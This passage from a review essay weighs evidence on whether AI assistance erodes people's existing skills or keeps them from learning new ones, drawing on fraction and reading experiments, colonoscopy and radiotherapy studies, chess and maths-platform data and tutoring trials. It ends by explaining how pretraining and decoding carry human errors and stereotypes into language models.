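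People chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers doesn't establish that hints are safer. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the chatbot, had worked alone throughout, just like the comparison group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. The chatbot can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more skilled or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less skilled or less motivated. All these groups did about equally well on the three opening problems, but three one-step problems are a crude test of how someone will cope with harder ones. Liu and colleagues accept that the comparison between hints and answers is "not necessarily causal". To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to decide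 at random who gets them.

### Lost ability or lost willingness?

Comparing the whole chatbot group with the whole comparison group is much safer, because participants were assigned at random. The second and third experiments therefore give decent estimates of the skilling effect of about ten minutes' AI use, which is negative, but they don't establish what changed in people.

The chatbot group may have lost nothing, and the other group may have improved because it practised while the chatbot group collected answers. The first of the final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated an earlier one, and the second also contained 2/3 + 1/4. People who had worked out that sum by hand a few minutes earlier, and seen the correct solution if they got it wrong, had an advantage. Practice explains the reading results less completely, since each question had new texts, but it may have helped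 people get used to the type of question.

The instructions also differed between the groups in the second experiment. The researchers strongly encouraged only the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time. People who already had their working on paper may have found the last three problems easier for that reason alone.

Annoyance may also have played a part. The second experiment took a sidebar away from both groups, but losing some worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing a helper that does all the work. People might react the same way to losing a calculator or a friend's help halfway through a task, but the experiments had no such group for comparison. Participants also received a fixed fee of about three dollars, with nothing extra for right answers, so skipping a tedious problem made sense for anyone who mainly wanted to finish.

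Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, but people also skip problems they can't do. Skipping also can't account for the whole drop in problems solved. In the second experiment, the chatbot group skipped 3 percentage points more of the problems than the comparison group and solved 6 points fewer, so extra skipping explains at most half the gap. On the problems they attempted, the chatbot group got about 79% right, against 83% for the comparison group. They could have made those extra mistakes because they forgot a method or because they didn't bother to check.

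These results suggest a loss of willingness more than a loss of ability, since adults are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. Missed practice may explain as much of the drop as either. The evidence for lost willingness is also uneven. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading experiment but unclear in the better of the two fraction experiments, and the exclusion problem may have affected the result in the other.

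Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. And people who don't struggle with problems may never find out what they can manage. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. If the first is right, the effect could compound, because each task handed to AI would make the next feel harder to do alone. That would matter a great deal for learning, which depends on people sticking with things they find difficult.

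The final test had only three questions and came right after participants lost access to the chatbot, so it can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. The effect might build up over months and years of daily use, as Liu and colleagues worry, or it might wear off within an hour.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

Evidence about skills that took decades to build comes from medicine, and it concerns image-recognition software rather than generative AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The software can analyse the video as it comes in and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

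Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on some days and off others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

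Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it. This fall of about a fifth matters to patients because higher detection rates go with better cancer prevention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified this as the only study with direct evidence of deskilling.

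The main objection is that the two groups of patients differed. Budzyń and colleagues used existing records rather than randomly assigning patients to the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more were men. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the groups may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 of the relevant colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. For more than a third of the patients, the reason for the colonoscopy is unknown. If people from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

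In the colonoscopies done *with* AI, doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. This kind of software usually raises detection in randomised trials, so one would expect the assisted rate to be higher than the original. A group of patients less prone to adenomas would explain why it wasn't. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors had got worse and the software only partly compensated. They add that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have already come to depend on it. The same distortion arises when a company switches its AI off for a day to see how much it helps.

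The study also included only 19 doctors, and most of the drop came from the five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The clinics that started with the highest rates also had the largest drops. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the drop.

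Margondai and colleagues find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, since neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the average number of advanced ones fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, also about a fifth, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The average for advanced adenomas held steady, but the doctors found only about 50 before and 40 after, too few to reveal a moderate change.

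A more serious gap is that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so it can't show whether they had become worse at seeing adenomas or had started looking less carefully. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest something in between, which they call "skill reallocation". When software reliably marks growths, doctors may focus less on scanning each frame and more on making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this isn't harmful in itself and becomes unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. That is a fair point about how to manage AI, but it doesn't help patients who are examined without it.

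In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

### A trial that took the software away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their study in advance. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) 5 millimetres or larger.

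| Percentage of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the colonoscopies. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did very few colonoscopies in the third phase, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the software to teach doctors something lasting, and they found no sign of that either.

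This is better evidence than the Polish study in some ways, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. No group of doctors went without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors reached the third phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and they might have improved a good deal in that time anyway, which could hide a loss. There were only three of them, and they did 56 colonoscopies in total in the third phase, too few to show whether they had changed. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may have paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it. They showed no significant change, but their results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

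Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when software was marking polyps. If doctors get used to waiting for a marker, they may search less actively on days without the software, then recover the habit when they have to work without it all the time. They would then have become less attentive, which could still cause deaths, without losing the ability to find polyps.

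Other evidence makes even this uncertain. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after a clinic introduced the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study can't show that the software did no harm.

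### Rusting intuition in a cancer clinic

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cancer specialists as having found "a gradual erosion of expertise". That study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), followed 42 people at a North American hospital system during their first year with software that drafts radiotherapy plans. Most were doctors, physicists and dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans. A plan has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The software proposes doses, and the staff review and adjust them.

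The work here is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning, because staff have to weigh several different plans that may all be acceptable for the same patient. This software isn't a chatbot either.

Planning radiation treatment became 15% faster with the software. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the software's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He less often sensed immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

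These are experienced people describing their own work, so their accounts deserve weight. But Ehsan and colleagues relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud while working, with no comparison group. The only check on what anyone could do without the software was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch. They finished it but took longer than they used to. Many of the doctors had also been hostile to AI from the beginning and feared that it would replace them, which may have affected what they noticed. Staff may also have missed some losses, since people can lose a skill without realising it. "Erosion of expertise" fairly summarises what the staff felt was happening, but the study did not measure whether their skills had declined.

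Some of them tried to prevent it. One made a plan without the software at least once a week. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet made people think first while keeping the software's speed. Ehsan and colleagues report that these habits kept people's intuition sharp, though they did not test that either.

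### What carries over to chatbots

We can't use the size of the colonoscopy effect, if there is one, to estimate how much a chatbot might weaken someone's reasoning. Scanning a video for growths is a different skill from building an argument. The software also takes over much less of the job than a chatbot can. A doctor who uses it still steers the camera and looks at the bowel, so gets plenty of practice, whereas someone who has a chatbot write every report may get almost none. That could make chatbots more harmful to skills. But doctors can practise colonoscopy only at work, while most people reason about other things all day.

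The risk that people relax when they usually have help seems more likely to carry over. An editor used to AI catching errors might read less carefully on a day when the AI is down, but return to normal within a week.

Research on pilots gives some reason to think that reasoning is more vulnerable than other skills. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Casner and colleagues in which automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. But in their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a different study as showing that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

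Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, conclude from the Polish and Norwegian studies together that it is unclear whether the harms of AI assistance extend to skills people already have. A convincing answer for chatbots would need a randomised trial lasting months, with people who are already good at some kind of reasoning. At the end, participants would take a test without AI and be paid for right answers, then take another such test after several weeks of working without AI.

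## What people fail to learn when AI does the work

The evidence on never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) is better than the evidence on deskilling (losing one) because learning is easier to study. Researchers can teach people something new, let some of them practise with AI, and test everyone without it the same day, whereas an expert's skill might take years to fade. The evidence on never-skilling includes a large experiment in a school and records of millions of maths exercises.

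### Why effort builds skill

One exercise from the school experiment asks for the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. A pupil has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope, work out that the slope is 2/3, write *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), and rearrange this to get 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. A pupil who asks a chatbot can get the same equation without doing any of this. Only the method will help with the next exercise, because the numbers will be different.

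*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research in which making learning more effortful helped people remember what they had learned and apply it elsewhere, even though they did worse at first. Scores during practice are therefore a poor guide to how much someone is learning. Students also benefit from reasoning through problems and explaining the steps themselves, according to research cited in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026).

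Some help is better than none for a beginner who can't get started. Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give. A worked solution can teach a lot to someone who studies it and then tries a similar problem. Richardson and colleagues argue that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, or to prove theorems by reading completed proofs, and that is true of people who only look. The risk with a chatbot is that people will take the solution and move on without studying it.

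### A thousand pupils with GPT-4

In the school experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions for nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had an ordinary chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor that ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. The researchers also gave the tutor the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

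| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had not used AI. So the tutor avoided the chatbot's harm but didn't teach pupils anything extra. In the calculator studies, pupils who had practised with a calculator did no worse on average when they had to work without one.

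Bastani and colleagues think most pupils with the ordinary chatbot were simply copying its answers. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. If it had, pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but the researchers found no sign of this.

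If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem. Current models would get nearly all of these exercises right, which would improve practice scores and give pupils even less reason to think. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solutions in their fraction experiments, and people still did worse once they lost access to the model.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less than others. Those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, but they had not. A school that relied on pupils' opinions or practice scores would conclude that both versions were helping.

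The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils learned in one sitting, not what they would remember at the end of the year. Practice scores also counted towards their final grades, which gave them a reason to copy. Pupils might copy less if teachers marked only the exam.

### A help button in chess training

Two of the same researchers joined Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD for a longer experiment, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). More than 200 students from chess clubs trained for 12 weeks with an AI tutor that gave them all automatic tips at key moments. Some students, chosen at random, could also press a button at any time for more help, including the best next move.

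Students with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The difference remained when the researchers tested them again some weeks after the training. Because both groups had some help from AI, the experiment can't show whether either learned more or less than it would have without AI.

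Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made the training less rewarding. If improvement is proportional to the number of games played, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain less than half of the difference, so students with the button probably learned less from each game as well.

Chess students with a help button used it about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, even though they knew it was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," Knowledge at Wharton reports. Strong players overused the button as much as beginners did. Having the button also set back students who had already been spending more time on chess, though by less.

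Help did the most harm on positions that were difficult for a student but within reach. It did little harm on easy positions, where there was little to learn, or on positions far beyond the student. The researchers call the middle range the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer (2026) suggests that a different name might have been better, because Vygotsky was describing problems that learners can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. Help is supposed to be useful in that zone. A button that reveals the best move leaves the student nothing to work out, unlike a coach who asks what the opponent is threatening.

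### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults learning at work have less reason than students to copy answers for marks, but they have deadlines. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. None had used it before. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

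The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The largest gap was on debugging, meaning finding out why code doesn't work. This is worrying if programmers are expected to supervise AI, because debugging is the skill they would need most. The AI group saved little time, taking about 23 minutes over the tasks compared with about 25 for the others, a difference that could be chance. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no commercial interest in finding this.

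Programmers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as those who had no AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning Trio. The groups were also probably small.

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understand a particular piece of code, which is different from learning a library. Participants wrote one short program themselves and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors that the researchers had inserted. On average, they found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Someone who has to repair a program at short notice will be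 slower if they never understood it, but these results don't show that participants became worse programmers or failed to improve.

### Millions of maths exercises

All these experiments gave people AI for a particular task. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues examined whether AI has changed how students learn outside experiments. They analysed 3.2 million attempts at exercises made between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online maths platform used in American schools and colleges.

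The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of exercise. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Graph problems are harder to hand over, because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Chatbot use should therefore have made students faster only on word problems, whereas a general improvement in their speed at maths, or easier exercises in ALEKS, should have made them faster on both kinds.

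After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems held steady. Over eleven quarters, time on word problems fell 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. This pattern fits AI use, since older students work alone more often and can more easily use a chatbot.

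The researchers also tested whether students had learned to solve word problems faster by themselves, perhaps with AI's help. They used 12.2 million response times from a related ALEKS test that colleges use to place new students in maths courses, which some students take under supervision and others take at home. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in the unsupervised tests, but did not fall in the supervised ones. If students had become faster themselves, their times should have fallen in both. This is strong evidence that students use AI in unsupervised tests. It also makes AI the most likely reason for the shorter study times, though the researchers did not compare supervised and unsupervised study.

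They then looked at whether students had learned less. Each placement test includes a question that the program selects regardless of how well the student is doing, so results can be compared across years. In supervised tests, students' odds of solving a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall in the odds is a smaller fall in the share of right answers. If students used to get 70% of word problems right, their odds were 70/30, or about 2.33. A 25% fall would lower the odds to 1.75, which corresponds to 1.75/2.75, or about 64% right. They would miss about six more problems in every hundred.

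This result is much less certain than the fall in study time. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds of a correct answer to a 44% fall. Students who used to get 70% right would now get between about 57% and just under 70%. The *p*-value is 0.037, so if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only likely explanation for results falling in supervised tests and rising in unsupervised ones. AI is by far the best explanation for the rise, since students can copy its answers at home, but the fall could have another cause. For example, if students had become worse at reading for reasons unrelated to AI, they would do worse on word problems under supervision but could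 still get the answers from a chatbot at home.

The study times and test results also come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check whether students who rushed their exercises later did badly on the tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company might benefit from evidence that schools need supervised tests and exercises that are hard to complete with AI. The researchers acknowledge that newer models can read graphs and operate a web browser, so graph problems may not stay hard for AI much longer.

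### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that AI, including an ordinary chatbot, improves learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the sessions were given access to ChatGPT and could use any other AI tools they liked. Everyone then took a test without AI.

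Students who were allowed to use AI got 63.0% of the questions right, compared with 56.3% for those who weren't. The difference is 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average student with AI ahead of about 61% of those without it. A week later, the AI group still scored 5.1 points higher on another test, which everyone took without AI. Graders also rated the AI group's second essay, written without help, better for style and relevance.

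The AI did different work here than in the Turkish experiment, which may be why the results seem to conflict. The Turkish pupils practised solving problems and then had to solve similar ones in the exam, so when the chatbot solved a practice problem, it did what they needed to learn to do. The Middlebury students were tested on a topic such as gene editing, and AI mostly explained ideas and wrote parts of an essay. Students allowed to use it spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Having AI draft the essay might have done more harm if the goal had been to teach essay writing from scratch.

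The gain was also modest. On the first test, which had only five questions, it amounted to about one more right answer for every three students with AI. Some students broke the rules during the test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. Students with better grades tended to gain more, which suggests that AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

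AI tutors designed for teaching have also done well. Contractor and Reyes describe trials in which classroom practice with a chatbot, guided by a teacher, raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 on the same scale, and one in which a tutor based on the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help were not significantly different from the gains from help written by human tutors.

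Across 13 randomised experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average effect of 0.18 in AI's favour, which is good evidence against the claim that AI generally prevents learning. But the average combines chatbots that will do all of a student's work with tutors designed not to, so a school can learn little from it about either. Reviews of a single subject can also reach a different conclusion. A meta-analysis of programming studies, described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), found that AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

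Short experiments don't establish what years of AI use will do. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer courses of AI use. That is mildly reassuring, but only for the lengths of time that researchers have studied. A week-long experiment can show that students remember some facts about gene editing, but not whether they can still teach themselves a difficult subject after four years of asking AI for explanations. Even over a period of weeks, in at least one experiment, described in Dolan (2026), students who used AI to study new material tended to remember less of it than students who studied without AI.

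### Thinking before asking

Of the Middlebury students who used AI, Contractor and Reyes classified about half as working *with* it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third as having it do the work for them. Those who worked with AI kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later. Those who had AI do the work wrote better essays while they had it, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone.

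In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference more precisely with logic puzzles. They asked 124 people to put six objects in the right order using five clues. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the score by a fraction of a point. The "AI" was a simple simulation that was always right, so wrong answers could not mislead anyone.

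The researchers randomly varied the price of help. People who could get it cheaply asked for it more often and then improved less than people who had no help, though the evidence for both differences was weak. In the final puzzles, they placed as many objects correctly as people who had never had help, but averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92.

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time on a puzzle that people spent before first asking for help. Someone who thinks for two minutes and then makes three requests scores higher on this measure than someone who makes one request immediately. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking alone improved more. The number of requests did not predict improvement after the researchers controlled for initial ability.

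This fits the idea that asking for help does little harm after a serious attempt. But people chose when to ask, and those who kept trying may have been more determined or more interested in the puzzles. The link with thinking time was barely statistically significant. It also depends mostly on 49 people, because the other 75 never asked for help and so counted as thinking alone the whole time. A better test would make some people wait two minutes before they could get help and give it to others immediately.

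### Hints, answers and reminders

If chatbots harm learning by giving students answers, developers can build ones that don't, as Bastani and colleagues did. Several companies now offer similar tools, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode, which emphasise guiding questions. Maier and colleagues point out that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, who may then depend on the system even more. They also note that students can get around the restriction, most simply by asking a different chatbot.

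Maier and colleagues left the answers available but tried to make people more aware of what they were asking for. In August 2026, they had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. While practising, most had a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem and gave the answer only if they explicitly asked for it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problem. The note did not tell them to ask for less help.

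People who saw these notes asked for the complete answer to about one problem in nine, compared with one in six for those who did not. They then got about 66% of the final problems right, compared with 60% for the others. The notes made people who had just asked for an answer less likely to ask again on the next problem, but did not stop people from asking for a first one.

Giving people points for relying less on the chatbot did not work as well. Some participants earned 10 points for a right answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate step, and 1 if they had asked for the answer. They used the chatbot less overall, but they did not ask for significantly fewer answers or do better in the final test. The points were worth no money, so a real reward might have had more effect. The points may also have discouraged people from asking for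 any help, including useful help.

The notes only brought people back to about the level of those who had practised without AI, who got 65% right. People who had the chatbot but neither the notes nor the points scheme got 62%, not significantly worse than those without AI. This may be because they had to ask explicitly for an answer and most never did. The evidence that the notes helped is also fairly weak. Maier and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect in advance and tested only for an effect in that direction. By the stricter test that most researchers use, the improvement in final scores would have narrowly missed significance.

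The chess students knew that the button was harming their progress, yet they pressed it more every month, which makes it harder to be optimistic about reminders. They may have needed a specific reminder at the right moment rather than general knowledge of the risk, or they may have needed less temptation. The economists Fudenberg and Levine (2026) show with a mathematical model in *Taking the Easy Way Out* that if resisting temptation takes effort, AI can leave people worse off even when they don't use it. But in the same model, AI can also lead people to acquire more skill.

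Hamsa Bastani recommends limiting the number of requests and adding a 30-second delay before each hint. Either would reduce the temptation while leaving help available. Maier and colleagues' participants practised for a single session. Over a longer course, they might have stopped reading the notes long before the twelfth week.

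## How human bias passes from text into a model

A pretrained language model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one if people usually write the wrong one. Pretraining scores the model on how well it predicts human text, so even a perfect predictor would do this.

### Matching the frequencies in the text

In pretraining, a model that gives probability *q* to the piece of text that actually comes next receives a penalty of −ln *q*. The penalty is 0 if the model was certain of that piece, and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0. Over a text of *n* pieces, training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty, known as the loss:

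*L* = −(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose many texts contain a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem. In 70% of them the next piece is the intuitive wrong answer, 10 cents, and in 30% it is the right answer, 5 cents. If the model gives the wrong answer probability *q* and the right one 1 − *q*, its expected loss is

*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 0.7. The loss is higher everywhere else:

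| Probability given to the wrong answer | Expected loss (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

A model that was 99% sure of the right answer would be about five times worse at predicting the text than one that reproduced the writers' mistakes at the rate they made them. However many answers are possible, the best predictor matches their frequencies in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the optimal pretrained model in the same way and note that the text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Real models only approximate this optimum, because an exact match would take far too much text.

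Models also make mistakes that aren't in their training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if the text had none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

Researchers found human biases in text-trained software well before ChatGPT. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied a program that represents each word by the words that appear near it. The program had linked flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, as people do, and had also picked up stereotypes about race and gender.

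*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed such stereotypes through the training of several small models. It tested which sentence a model gave a higher probability in pairs that differed only in whether they fitted a stereotype, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In one model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring general language ability. The preference also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. This correlation is what one would expect if models learn stereotypes by matching frequencies, though it does not prove that they do.

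### When copying becomes amplification

A chatbot has to turn a list of probabilities into an answer. The simplest method, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls greedy decoding, is to choose the most likely piece of text every time. With this method, a model that gives 10 cents a probability of 70% will always answer 10 cents. It will never give the right answer, which a randomly chosen writer would give 30% of the time.

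Most chatbots choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour likely pieces. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1, the wrong answer's probability stays at 70%. At *T* = 0.5, the software squares the two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, to get 0.49 and 0.09, so the wrong answer comes up 84% of the time.

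This amplification favours the majority answer, right or wrong. If 70% of writers had given the right answer, greedy decoding would have removed the mistake. A model can therefore be more accurate than the average writer on questions that most writers get right, and less accurate on those where most make the same mistake.

### The prompt decides which answer appears

So far the model has predicted the answer from the puzzle alone, but the surrounding text usually gives clues. Suppose three-quarters of the texts are forum posts, 90% of which give the wrong answer, and the rest are textbooks, 10% of which give the wrong answer. The overall share of wrong answers is still 70%. But a model that can distinguish forum posts from textbooks will give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 in a forum post and 0.1 in a textbook, which reduces its expected loss from 0.61 to 0.33.

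Pretraining therefore pushes a model to learn both the common error and the textbook correction, and where each tends to appear. With greedy decoding, this model would answer 10 cents to a question that reads like a forum post and 5 cents to one set out like a textbook exercise. Testing it with only one wording would misrepresent what it had learned.

Wording also has large effects in practice. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked a version of the open model Olmo-3-7B to choose a random number, and it answered 42 in 73% of attempts. When they put the request in everyday terms, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, it chose 42 only 13% of the time. Rewording had less effect on some other preferences. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the model always chose the monarch, and after rewording it still did 93% of the time. Across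 four models, only about a quarter of strong preferences persisted when the wording changed. None of these answers is wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models reason badly.

A model can also retain the frequencies from its training text without reproducing them in its answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to name a US state, and the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's figures closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this gap to post-training.

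### What examples and ratings add

In post-training, a model learns to predict example answers just as it learned to predict its pretraining text, so it picks up the habits of whoever wrote them. Vo and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B prompts with many valid answers and measured how often one answer dominated. The share of prompts where this happened rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after training on examples, 46.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5% after training with rewards for checked answers.

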